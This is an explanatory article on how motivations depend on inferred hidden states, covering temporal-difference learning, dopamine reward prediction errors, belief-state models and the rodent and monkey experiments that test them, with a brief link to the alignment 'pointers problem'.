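# Motivation over inferred latent variables: how values depend on a world model

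## What does it mean for a motivation to depend on a hidden variable?

A motivation over an inferred latent variable is a want for something the agent cannot observe and must infer from what it does observe. Many human wants are like this. People want their savings to be safe and their friends to be well, but they cannot perceive either directly. Neuroscientists study such wants mainly through dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release when reward is better than expected. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, encounter the same subject when they ask what a trained system's goals are about.

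Suppose someone wants a friend to be well. They see her face, and from that, her voice and some knowledge of her last few months, they estimate that she is probably fine. Their wish could be about the sensation (her smile), the estimate (their own confidence that she is well) or her actual state. These usually agree, and when they do, the person's behaviour doesn't reveal which one the wish is for. The difference shows in unusual cases where they disagree. Someone who wanted only the sensation would be content with a friend who smiled through an illness, or with a good photograph. Someone who wanted only the estimate would be as satisfied by a drug that firmly convinced them she was healthy as by her recovery. Someone who cares about the friend herself would refuse both and would telephone after the hospital appointment, even though the news might be bad. Most people would put themselves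 in the last group. But the friend's health can affect what they do only through their sensations and estimates, so it is harder than it looks to explain exactly what they are claiming.

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that the agent never observes directly and has to infer from observations, such as the friend's health. A hidden state is a latent variable that determines what will happen next in some task, such as which of two ports currently gives a reward. The agent's world model is its learned account of what exists and how it changes, which it uses both to infer and to predict. Its ontology is the set of things and properties from which it builds that model. A doctor's ontology includes infections and blood counts, while a small child's may include only "poorly" and "better", so the two could not have exactly the same wish about the same patient.

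### Reward, value and utility

Everyday speech uses "reward", "value" and "utility" almost interchangeably. Here they need to stay apart.

Reward is the signal that trains an agent. In an artificial system it is a number that arrives after each step, but in an animal it is harder to define. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) treat it as an operational concept, the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state. They point out that the same stimulus can be worth more or less to an animal depending on the animal's condition at the time.

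Value is the agent's learned prediction of future reward from a given state. For example, the sound of a tin opener has value for a cat that has learned to expect food after hearing it.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the friend being well has utility 1 and her being unwell has utility 0, and a visit would raise her chance of being well from 0.6 to 0.7, then visiting has a higher expected utility than not visiting.

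The most important difference between a utility function and reward or value is that a utility function can rank outcomes the agent will never perceive. People have preferences of this sort, for instance about how their children will fare after their own death. Reward is a signal that has to reach the agent to train it, and value is a forecast of that signal. An agent that forecasts its reward perfectly therefore does not yet have a utility function over anyone's health.

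### Learning from the difference between two predictions

The idea that animals learn from prediction errors came from conditioning experiments. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) gives a central place to blocking, which Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats in the 1960s. An animal first learns that a cue, such as a light, predicts an outcome. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and the same outcome follows the pair. The animal learns very little about the sound, even though the outcome has followed it many times. The light already fully predicted the outcome, so there was no error to learn from.

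In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation in which the change in a cue's associative strength is proportional to the gap between the outcome and the prediction. Their model works trial by trial and has no clock inside the trial. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, extends it to events as they unfold. Its target is the value of a state, the expected sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

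V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the expected value, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the definition would force a learner to wait for all its future rewards before it could check a single prediction. There is a way round this. The value of a state must equal, on average, the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. Whenever the two sides disagree, the learner has an error that it can use at once:

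δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. The reward prediction error, δ, is the reward plus the estimated value of the new state, minus the estimated value of the old one. The learner then changes V(s) by αδ, where α is the learning rate.

A two-step example shows how the error works. A light comes on, a tone follows, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1 and the trial ends. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and both values start at 0.

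| Trial | Error at the step from light to tone | Error when the juice arrives | V(light) afterwards | V(tone) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After many | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and it raises the value of the tone to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to tone produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, although no juice has arrived yet, because the monkey has moved from a state with no value to one with some. Over further trials, value spreads backwards until both errors within the trial disappear. The onset of the light still produces an error of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it comes without warning, after a long pause whose value is close to 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice from the trained monkey, the error at the end of the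 tone is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

### The dopamine hypothesis of 1997

Schultz and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast this error. The evidence came from recordings of single neurons in alert monkeys. When a monkey touched a piece of apple or received a little fruit juice without any signal beforehand, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst. In one task, the monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared. At first the burst followed the juice. After several days of training, it followed the light instead, and the expected juice produced no burst. When the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons responded in these ways.

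The neurons' firing closely matches δ, with a burst for a positive error, no change for zero and a dip for a negative one. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so the proposal is that they signal the error as a change from a steady background rate. The proposal also predicts, for example, that if a monkey learns that one light leads to a second and the second to juice, omitting the second light should produce a dip when that light was due, even though a light is not itself a reward. The error could both correct the predictions and steer choice, since an animal that repeats whatever it was doing when dopamine rose will tend to collect more reward. But the error does not carry any detail about the reward, since apple and juice produced the same burst.

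Recordings alone can't show whether the signal causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues tested this in 2013 with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. When they activated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking procedure, the rats learned about the added cue they would otherwise have ignored, as the hypothesis requires. Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also stress that dopamine neurons vary. The pattern is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of midbrain cells, to the ventral striatum, and many dopamine neurons elsewhere behave quite differently.

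The 1997 version of the theory made two assumptions that matter for everything about hidden variables.

The first concerns the state, s, which Schultz and colleagues built from sensory cues. In their example of a rat in a maze, the rat's state is the collection of cues that go with each position. They also assumed that future cues and rewards depend only on the current cues and not on past ones (the Markov property). The data already strained this assumption, because the dip came more than a second after the light with no event in between to mark the moment, so the monkey must have kept time internally. To handle this, the model represented each cue as a row of signals, one for every time step after its onset, each with its own adjustable weight. It added up the weights of the active signals to get the value. The model thus simply assumed that elapsed time was part of the state, as if it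 were one more thing the monkey could see. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this.

The other assumption in the original model, as Dudhabhate and Costa describe it, is that there is a single value function, updated only by directly experienced changes in value. In the example above, the light is never paired with the juice, but it gains value because the monkey has experienced the light followed by a tone that already had value. Without that experience, the light's value would have stayed at zero. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, derives a testable prediction from the model. Because it adjusts the weights only of cues that are present, a cue that has never preceded either reward or another cue that predicts reward should evoke no dopamine response. Value stored in this way is called cached value. Inferred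 value is value that an agent works out from a world model for something it has never itself experienced together with reward.

### When the cues do not settle the state

Even in a simple task, the current cues may not be enough to determine the right action. *Uncovering the 'state'* (Langdon, Song and Niv, 2019) describes a task with a coloured light and a lever. Pressing the lever brings reward after a green light, and leaving it alone brings reward after a red one. The light goes out before the lever appears, so the animal sees the same cues on every trial, even though the state and the right action depend on which colour the light was.

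Langdon and colleagues distinguish the observation that the environment provides, the state that the agent infers, and the environment's true state, which generates the events. These correspond to the smile, the estimate and the friend's actual health. The inferred state can include too little or too much. An animal that remembers there was a light but not its colour will find the task more random than it is. One that also treats each room temperature as a different state may learn accurately but slowly, because it rarely meets the same state twice. Part of the true state may also be impossible to observe. For example, the day of the week might determine whether the experimenters are giving out rewards. A delay between a cue and its outcome hides part of the true state too, so the silent second before the monkey's juice was a small example of the same problem.

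An agent that cannot see the state can still hold probabilities about it, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise them. For a hypothesis h and an observation o,

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(o | h) is the likelihood, how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. P(o) is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

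Suppose an observer thinks it 80 per cent likely that the friend is well. She smiles nine times out of ten when she is well and four times out of ten when she is not. If she smiles, the two products are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for "well" and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for "unwell", so the probability that she is well rises to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 90 per cent. If the observer instead knew that she hides her troubles and smiles 85 per cent of the time even when unwell, the same smile would raise the probability only to about 81 per cent. The sensation is the same in both cases, but the observer uses a different world model to interpret it.

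An agent's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states, given everything it has observed so far. Here, it is 0.9 for well and 0.1 for unwell. The belief state takes the place of the full record of past observations. When a new observation arrives, the agent first uses its world model to work out how the hidden state may have changed, then applies Bayes' rule again. Suppose a week passes in which a well friend stays well with probability 0.95 and an unwell one recovers with probability 0.3. The probability that she is well changes from 90 per cent to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5 per cent. If she then does not smile, it falls to about 56 per cent. If she had not smiled at the start, when the prior was 80 per cent, it would have fallen to 40 per cent.

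Bayes' rule also applies to unknowns other than the current state. In Gershman's model, the learner keeps a probability distribution over how strongly each cue predicts reward, and it learns faster about the cues it is less sure about.

The error formula contains V(s) and V(s′), so an animal that does not know which state it is in must substitute something of its own for them. Does its brain compute dopamine errors over the cues in front of it, or over its beliefs about what lies behind them? *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, interprets the mouse experiments of Qian, Burrell and colleagues in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) as support for beliefs. Writing a year later, Dudhabhate and Costa think the whole framework will probably be either much improved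 or abandoned.

The other question is what a goal is about if it is defined over the variables of a model. This question would remain even if neuroscientists agreed on every detail of dopamine. The variable "well" and the 90 per cent attached to it are both in the head of the person who cares. The goal is presumably about the friend, not the number, but we still need an account of what connects the variable to her. Writers on AI alignment call the lack of such an account the pointers problem.

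## How are dopamine errors computed when the state has to be inferred?

An animal that is unsure which state it is in can still compute a reward prediction error by averaging over the possible states. In 2006 Nathaniel Daw, Aaron Courville and David Touretzky proposed that dopamine errors depend on such an average, and in 2010 Rajesh Rao showed how a simple network of neurons could produce it. Their approach, belief-state temporal-difference learning, keeps the error δ from the 1997 theory but replaces the current cues with the animal's belief state.

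### The rule, step by step

Starkweather and Uchida set out the rule in a review chapter, *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*. Each hidden state s has a weight w(s), the cached value of being in that state. At every moment the learner goes through four steps.

1. It updates its belief, first for how the state may have changed and then for the new observation o: b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s)b(s). Here P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, the sum runs over all the old states, and ∝ stands for rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.
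2. It computes the value of the belief, V(b) = Σ b(s)w(s), which is the average of the weights, with likelier states counting for more.
3. It computes the error from two successive beliefs, δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b).
4. It shares out the correction in proportion to the old belief, Δw(s) = αδb(s). A state that the animal thought 90 per cent likely takes nine-tenths of the change.

Suppose a bird lands near a bush that is either full of fruit or already stripped. From earlier visits, it has learned a weight of 8 for full bushes and 2 for stripped ones. It thinks the two are equally likely, so the value of its belief is 5. Then another bird flies out with a berry, which is three times as likely if the bush is full. The first bird now puts the probability of a full bush at 0.75, and the value of its belief rises to 6.5. It hasn't eaten anything yet, so the reward is 0 and, ignoring discounting, the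 error is 0 + 6.5 − 5 = 1.5. The error is positive only because the bird now thinks the bush is probably full. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight goes up by 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, where 0.5 is the probability the bird gave each state before it saw the berry.

The bird then searches the bush and finds food worth 4, so the error is 4 − 6.5 = −2.5. The weight for full bushes falls by about 0.19, and the weight for stripped bushes falls by about 0.06. The second weight falls even though 4 is more than the bird expected from a stripped bush. This happens because the same error updates both weights, and each weight's share depends only on how likely the bird thought that state was.

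When the animal is certain of its state, b(s) is 1 for that state and 0 for all others, and the four steps become ordinary temporal-difference learning. Only the first step requires the world model. The weights are still cached values, so the rule gives no value to a state the animal has never had reason to think it was in.

A 1998 experiment had already suggested that something like the first step was missing from the original theory. Jeffrey Hollerman and Wolfram Schultz trained monkeys with a fixed delay between a cue and a reward, then occasionally gave the reward half a second early. Dopamine neurons fired strongly at the early reward, as the theory predicts, but they did not dip half a second later, at the usual time. In the 1997 model, the row of time signals that the cue sets off keeps running after the early reward, so the model wrongly predicts a dip. Some modellers fixed this by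 having every reward reset the row, but that leaves open what should happen when no reward arrives to mark the end of the wait. A learner with a belief state can treat the early reward as proof that the wait is over, and a long period without reward as weaker evidence of the same thing.

### When the reward might not come

In Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues' *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time* (2017), mice smelled an odour and then waited for a reward, with a delay that varied from trial to trial. The task had two versions, which differed only in whether the reward came on every trial or on 90 per cent of them.

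The dopamine response to the reward decreased with delay when the reward was certain, but increased with delay when the reward came on only 90 per cent of trials. Earlier experiments with variable delays, in which the reward always came, had found only the decrease.

To see why the slope should reverse, consider what a mouse can infer while it waits. In the 90 per cent task there are two hidden states: either a reward is on its way or the trial is already over and nothing is coming. Suppose that a share F of the possible delays has gone by without a reward. Rewarded trials in which the mouse is still waiting make up 0.9(1 − F) of all trials, and unrewarded trials make up 0.1. The probability that a reward is still coming is therefore

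0.9(1 − F) / (0.9(1 − F) + 0.1)

In the 90 per cent task, the probability that a reward is still coming is 0.9 at the start, 0.82 when half of the possible delays have passed without one, and 0.47 when nine-tenths have. A mouse that tracks this probability expects less and less, so a late reward surprises it more than an early one. In the 100 per cent task, waiting doesn't make the reward less likely. The reward is certain and getting nearer, so discounting reduces its value less and less, and a late reward hardly surprises the mouse.

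Both slopes appear in a simplified version of the task. The reward is worth 1 and arrives after one of nine equally likely delays, spaced 0.2 seconds apart. Future reward is discounted by a factor of 0.98 per 0.2-second step. After the reward arrives, the mouse expects nothing more for the moment.

| Delay before the reward | Probability, just before, that it is still coming (90% task) | Error at the reward (100% task) | Error at the reward (90% task) |
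|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2.0 s | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2.8 s | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The original 1997 model cannot produce this reversal. It has no separate state for "nothing is coming", so its errors vary with the frequency of each delay in the same way in both tasks.

The rising slope could also arise because animals time long intervals less accurately than short ones, so that late rewards are always somewhat surprising. Starkweather's group controlled for this when they repeated the experiment a year later. A second odour always led to reward after exactly 2.8 seconds, and the first odour sometimes did. In the 90 per cent task, the dopamine response to a reward at 2.8 seconds was clearly larger after the first odour. The mice had waited equally long in both cases, but after the first odour they had already passed many moments at which the reward might have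 come.

The rising slope is good evidence because the experimenters set the only quantity that differed between the tasks, the probability of reward. Changing it from 1 to 0.9 in a single model is enough to reverse the slope, so they did not have to guess at a new state space for each task.

### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

If another brain area computes the belief and sends it to the dopamine neurons, then disrupting that area should impair the belief but leave the rest of the computation intact. Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, tested this in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that earlier studies had linked to timing. They used a virus to give neurons there an artificial receptor, then gave the mice a drug that acts on the receptor to quieten those neurons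 for a session. On alternate days, the mice received saline instead. In a check on two mice, the drug reduced the firing of more than 60 per cent of the recorded neurons to less than half their normal rate.

Four mice learned each task. In the 100 per cent task, the 42 dopamine neurons recorded on control days and the 42 recorded during silencing showed the same falling responses. In the 90 per cent task, the 41 control neurons showed the usual rise, but the average over the 47 neurons recorded during silencing was flat.

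Individual neurons varied considerably around that flat average. In the 90 per cent task, responses fell with delay in 12 of 41 neurons on control days and in 24 of 47 during silencing. Many neurons had thus switched to the pattern seen in the 100 per cent task, as if the reward were now certain. The mice don't seem to have simply lost track of time, since that should also have impaired them in the 100 per cent task, where the falling slope depends on timing too. Their dopamine neurons also still dipped at about the right moment when the experimenters withheld a reward that normally came after a fixed delay.

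Starkweather and colleagues then impaired their model in two ways. In one version they fixed the belief that a reward was coming at 100 per cent but let the model's clock run normally. In the other they left the belief alone and blurred the clock. The fixed belief reproduced the recordings. The blurred clock did not, because it also flattened the responses in the 100 per cent task and removed the dips. To match the flat average, they had to apply the fixed belief in only 60 per cent of the simulations. They had some reason to apply it only partially, since the silencing was incomplete and affected only one side of the brain, but they chose 60 per cent to fit the data. The statistical evidence for the shift in slopes was also modest (p = 0.038).

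Silencing changed the errors that dopamine neurons signalled in the 90 per cent task, but it did not change how the mice licked while they waited for the reward. This is awkward for anyone interested in motivation, because licking before a reward is the usual measure of what a mouse expects. Perhaps the untouched half of the brain was enough to guide the licking, or perhaps licking depends on a different estimate from the one that reaches the dopamine neurons.

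The same paper suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex, a neighbouring area, supplies the list of possible states, and the medial prefrontal cortex works out how probable each one is. The silencing results fit this. The mice could still tell a wait from the pause between trials when something they could perceive marked the difference, so they had not lost the states altogether, but they could no longer shift probability from one to the other while nothing perceptible was happening.

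### One odour and two sizes of reward

In these tasks belief changes with time, so it is hard to separate completely from timing. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (Babayan, Uchida and Gershman, 2018) removed the variable delay and made reward size the hidden state. Eleven mice smelled the same odour on every trial and received sugar water two seconds after it began. Trials came in blocks of five, and every trial in a block gave the same amount, either 1 or 10 microlitres. A tone marked the start of each block but did not indicate which kind it was. The mice learned to identify the block from the first reward, and from the second trial onwards they licked at a steady low or high rate to match.

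After more than twenty days of this, the experimenters introduced a few blocks of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres. Over the whole experiment, each mouse had on average 3,980 trials with each of the two familiar sizes and only 42 with each of the new ones.

Suppose a mouse gets 4 microlitres on the first trial of a block. This is nearer to the 1 microlitre expected in a small block than to the 10 expected in a big one, so the mouse is 90 per cent confident that the block is small. On the second trial it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 microlitres. It gets 4 again, and the error is +2.1. If the first reward had been 6 microlitres and the mouse had been 90 per cent confident of a big block, it would have expected 9.1 on the second trial. Another 6 would then have given a negative error, −3.1, despite being a larger reward than 4.

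A learner with a single state for the odour would expect the average of the two familiar sizes, 5.5 microlitres. Its errors would be −1.5 for 4 microlitres and +0.5 for 6, so the larger reward would produce the more positive error. Faster learning would not change this. If the learner initially expects V and moves a fraction α of the way towards the first reward, r, its error when r is delivered again on the second trial is (1 − α)(r − V), which increases linearly with r for any α below 1.

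The 90 per cent figures are only illustrative. In the model that Babayan and colleagues used, the mouse perceives amounts with some noise and compares them with the two sizes it knows. If it starts out thinking both kinds of block equally likely, it will favour the small block when it perceives less than 5.5 microlitres and the big block when it perceives more. A reward of 6 is closer to that boundary than a reward of 4, so it leaves the mouse less sure. With enough noise to make the mouse 90 per cent sure of a small block after 4 microlitres, it would be about 68 per cent sure of a big block after 6, and the second error would be about −1.1. This is smaller in magnitude than −3.1 but still negative, whereas the single-state prediction is positive.

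On the first trial of a block, the dopamine response rose steadily with reward size, so the mice could tell the new sizes apart and did not perceive them all as 1 or 10 microlitres. On the second trial, the response no longer rose steadily. It was relatively high for the smaller new sizes and relatively low for the larger ones, as the belief-state model predicts. One sentence in the paper's results gives the opposite order, but the model fits and the licking both agree with the prediction. From the second trial to the third, the mice licked more before the smaller new rewards and less before the larger ones. Their anticipatory licking did not change for 1 or 10 microlitres, where their expectations needed no further correction.

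The experimenters fitted six models to each mouse's dopamine responses, and only those with belief states could reproduce the pattern on the second trial. One of the models that fit less well had a third state for the new reward sizes. Apparently the mice treated a 4-microlitre block as an unusual small-reward block, at least while 4-microlitre blocks were rare.

Other parts of the data distinguish the models less clearly. The best belief-state model also predicted licking data it had not been fitted to, but the single-state model predicted them nearly as well (p = 0.032 for the difference), and neither model did significantly better on the dopamine response to the odour. One mouse showed the pattern strongly on the second trial and only faintly afterwards, while another showed it until the end of the block. Because the two states here differ only in reward size, a belief about the state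 is nearly the same as a belief about the next reward.

Two other tasks avoid this because their hidden state is not an amount. In 2017 Armin Lak and colleagues reported dopamine recordings from monkeys that judged which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving. Because of noise in perception, a monkey could answer correctly or incorrectly for the same dots. Dopamine activity differed between right and wrong answers, and matched the probability of reward given what the monkey had likely perceived. A model that learns a value for each visible stimulus doesn't predict this difference.

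The other task comes from *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, in which mice repeatedly choose between two options. If a mouse stores a separate value for each option, it changes only the value of the one it just tried. A mouse can learn about both options from either one if it infers which is currently good, since a failure on the left is a reason to expect success on the right. Its later prediction errors on the right should therefore depend on what happened on the left. This kind of inference strongly and consistently influenced dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum.

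### Can a well-chosen set of states explain anything?

In all of these models, a researcher chooses the list of states. If a model fails, the researcher can add a state, split one in two or change the transitions between states. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, object that this flexibility is unlimited, so the theory in its present form cannot be falsified. They propose a rival theory in which dopamine does not signal reward prediction errors.

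In their theory, an animal learns mainly by looking back from a reward to find which events precede rewards more often than chance would predict. This differs from learning how often a cue leads to reward. For example, food may follow every bell even though most food arrives without a bell. The model keeps a fading memory trace of each kind of event and compares the trace at the moment of reward with its average level. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the result into a forward prediction, combines the backward and forward measures, and subtracts whatever other cues already explain. The result is called the adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). The theory proposes that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

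Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in mice for which the two theories made different and often opposite predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, where support for the error theory had been strongest, and report that all eleven results favoured their own account.

Some of the results are hard to dismiss. In the first test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. Their dopamine response grew over time, whereas an error signal should be largest at the beginning, when the drops are a complete surprise, and then shrink a little. The mice licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't just slow to discover that they liked it. In another test, a first cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue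 until the reward. All the mice still learned the task, and the first cue came to evoke dopamine in all of them. Under the error model, the suppression should have stopped the first cue from gaining any value.

Belief-state theorists can answer some of the other tests. For example, when Jeong and colleagues permanently lengthened the delay between cue and reward from 3 seconds to 9, they found no dip in dopamine at 3 seconds, although conventional models predict one. But a mouse that has worked out the new rule has no reason to expect anything at 3 seconds. Jeong and colleagues also found no sign that the error moves gradually backwards from the reward to the cue during learning, as the original theory predicts it should. Starkweather and Uchida argue that belief-state models do not need this movement, because an animal can learn that a cue leads to reward separately from learning when the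 reward will come. Both answers are reasonable, but both use the freedom that the critics complain about.

In the conventional model, once an animal has learned a task, its dopamine activity during a fixed wait for reward should be at its resting level. In some experiments it climbs slowly instead. *The role of state uncertainty in the dynamics of dopamine* (Mikhael, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives the climb from prediction errors in an animal that is unsure of its state and gets sensory feedback during the wait. Jeong and colleagues derive it from ANCCR. Since both theories can produce the climb, its existence does not favour either.

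Qian and colleagues looked for a case in which the theories could not both be right. They started from one of the eleven tests, in which extra rewards between trials had weakened the dopamine response to a cue even though the cue still led to reward as often as before. Out of every 100 trials, 40 began with odour A, and 30 of those ended in reward. Another 20 began with odour B, which meant no reward, and the remaining 40 were blank. They then added 30 extra rewards to the blank trials. One group of mice received these rewards without warning. For a control group, a new odour, C, came before each extra reward.

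Events occur together at almost the same rates in the two conditions. In both, odour A leads to reward 75 per cent of the time, trials without odour A lead to reward 50 per cent of the time, and odour A precedes half of all rewards. A theory based on how often events occur together should therefore predict nearly the same response to odour A in both groups.

Mice that got the extra rewards without warning licked less after odour A than before, while those that got them after odour C did not. The dopamine response to odour A dropped sharply in the first group (eight recorded mice) and much less in the second (five). Qian and colleagues ran the ANCCR model with 21,000 combinations of its parameters, including the ones its inventors had published, and none reproduced this pattern.

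Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference, but only if the period between trials has a value of its own. The error when odour A appears is the discounted value of the state it signals, minus the value of the state just before the odour. Unannounced rewards make that earlier state more valuable, because a reward might come at any moment, so the error is smaller. Announced rewards raise that state's value less, because an odour and a delay of a few seconds always come first. Qian and colleagues compared four ways of describing the time between trials.

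| States between trials | Predicted response to odour A after adding rewards | Agreement with the mice |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change in either group | Wrong |
| One for each moment since the last trial | Falls in both groups alike | Wrong |
| One unchanging background state | Falls more with unannounced rewards | Right, but only with unusually steep discounting |
| An early and a late stage, with a belief about which it is | Falls more with unannounced rewards | Right, with discounting in the range that others have measured |

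The table supports the critics in one respect, because the theory's success depends on which row the researcher picks, and the winning row was not the one the same laboratory had used before. The 2018 model treated the whole period between trials as a single state. Qian and colleagues split it into two, with a fixed chance of moving from the first to the second. The task partly justifies this, because each interval had a long fixed part followed by a random one, and a mouse could not tell exactly where it was in the interval. But they settled on this version after comparing it with others on the same data.

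They then tested the two-stage model on behaviour that had not been used in the comparison. Odour B meant that no reward would come for at least ten seconds. After odour B, the value between trials should stay flat if there is a single background state, but climb if there are two stages, as the mouse becomes more confident that the late stage has begun. Mice that were getting unannounced rewards stopped licking after odour B and then gradually began again, as the two-stage model predicts (p = 0.041). The model also predicts a smaller dopamine response to odour A in a mouse that is already licking a lot just before it, and so presumably expects a reward soon. The eight mice showed a trend in this direction, but it just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

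Modellers can also limit their freedom of choice by having a network learn its own representation of the state. Qian and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, using only the sequence of odours and rewards as input and temporal-difference errors as the training signal. Networks with 50 units reproduced the main results for odour A and odour B in both groups. The experimenters could also decode the probabilities of the handmade belief-state model from the activity of the units, more accurately in larger networks. They could recover the early stage between trials to some degree from every network that reproduced the drop in the response to odour A, although this stage had not been built into the networks.

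The experiment is strong evidence against ANCCR in its original form. It does much less to explain the other results from ANCCR's inventors, such as the growing response to random drops of sugar or the learning that survived the suppression of dopamine. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* says the experiment reaffirms the error theory, which seems right for cues and contingencies but too broad for all eleven tests. The networks also do not show how a mouse acquires its states. They learned from large batches of simulated trials in a way that Qian and colleagues consider biologically implausible, and the task was simple enough that they only had to predict the next reward.

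## How does the brain learn which hidden states there are?

An animal in a task with hidden states has to learn a model of which states exist, how they follow each other and what each makes likely. It also has to learn how good each state is and what to do in it. The belief-state rule explains only how the animal learns values, because it assumes that the animal already has the model. Qian and colleagues' networks learned their own states, but by a method that a mouse could not use.

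Behaviour can also change without either kind of learning. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, give the example of the weekend. People behave differently on Saturdays because they know what day it is, not because they relearn each Saturday what going to work is worth. Similarly, an animal that changes its behaviour after a reward may have changed a stored value, or only its belief about the current state.

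### Rewards as evidence

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues designed a task to separate these possibilities. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port and then, on most trials, chose between a left and a right port. Its choice lit up one of two reward ports, one above the centre and one below. For a given mouse, going left might light the upper port 80 per cent of the time and the lower port 20 per cent, with the opposite odds for going right. These odds stayed fixed, but the chance of water at each reward port changed between unannounced blocks of trials. In some blocks the upper port gave water 80 per cent of the time and the lower port 20 per cent, in others the reverse, and in neutral blocks each gave water half the time. The best first choice therefore depended on a single hidden variable, which was whether the upper or lower port was currently more likely to give water.

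Eighteen mice completed 181,323 trials in total. They tended to repeat a choice after finding water at the port it usually led to, and to switch after finding water at the port it rarely led to, since switching was then the best way to get back to where the water had been. After an unrewarded trial, the port they had reached made little difference to how likely they were to repeat their choice.

Two different strategies could produce this behaviour. A mouse might store a separate value for each reward port and use its knowledge of the 80/20 odds to work out how to reach the better one. Or it might hold a belief about which port was good and have a fixed habit for each case, such as going left whenever the upper port was good. After the researchers adjusted both models for the weak effect of failures, the models fitted the mice's choices about equally well.

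The strategies do make different predictions about dopamine. Suppose, ignoring the neutral blocks, that a mouse thinks the two reward ports are equally likely to be the good one, so it expects water half the time at either. It then finds water at the upper port. Water is four times as likely there if the upper port is the good one than if the lower port is, so the probability that the upper port is the good one rises to 0.8. The expected reward rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 at the upper port and falls to 0.32 at the lower port. A mouse that learns a separate value for each port would raise its estimate for the upper port and leave the lower one at 0.5. If the lower port lights up on the next trial, only the mouse that infers a hidden state should be disappointed.

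The recordings matched this prediction. A reward at one port lowered the dopamine response when the other port lit up on the next trial, in the ventral tegmental area and in both recorded parts of the striatum. In the nucleus accumbens, the effect also changed sign when the outcome arrived. A prediction error should change sign in this way, because a state's value adds to the error when the animal enters the state and subtracts from it when the animal leaves. The effect did not reverse in the other two areas. Dopamine also varied with the recent rate of reward and the direction of the mouse's movements, so the prediction error was only one of several signals.

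### Artificial errors that change nothing

If the dopamine burst at the outcome makes a reward influence the next choice, an artificial burst at that moment should act like a reward. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues tested this with optogenetics in seven new mice and five controls. On a quarter of trials in each session, they activated dopamine neurons either just after the first choice or when a sound announced the outcome.

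Activation just after the choice made the mice slightly more likely to repeat it (p = 0.008). Activation at the outcome had no detectable effect on the next choice, even though natural dopamine responses were largest at that moment. The researchers calculated that the data were about 21 times more probable if the activation had no effect on choice than if it acted like a reward. Silencing the neurons in seven other mice also had no effect on choice, with a corresponding ratio of about 16.

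The manipulations clearly worked. Mice would poke a port just to receive the activation, and in a simpler task they chose an option less often when silencing followed it. Activation at the outcome also made the mice start the next trial sooner.

To explain the results, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues simulated two connected networks. A recurrent network representing the frontal cortex learned only to predict the next observation. A second network, representing the basal ganglia (a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum), received the first network's activity as input and learned values and actions from reward prediction errors. To predict whether water would come, the cortical network had to retain information about earlier outcomes across trials, so its activity came to track which port was good.

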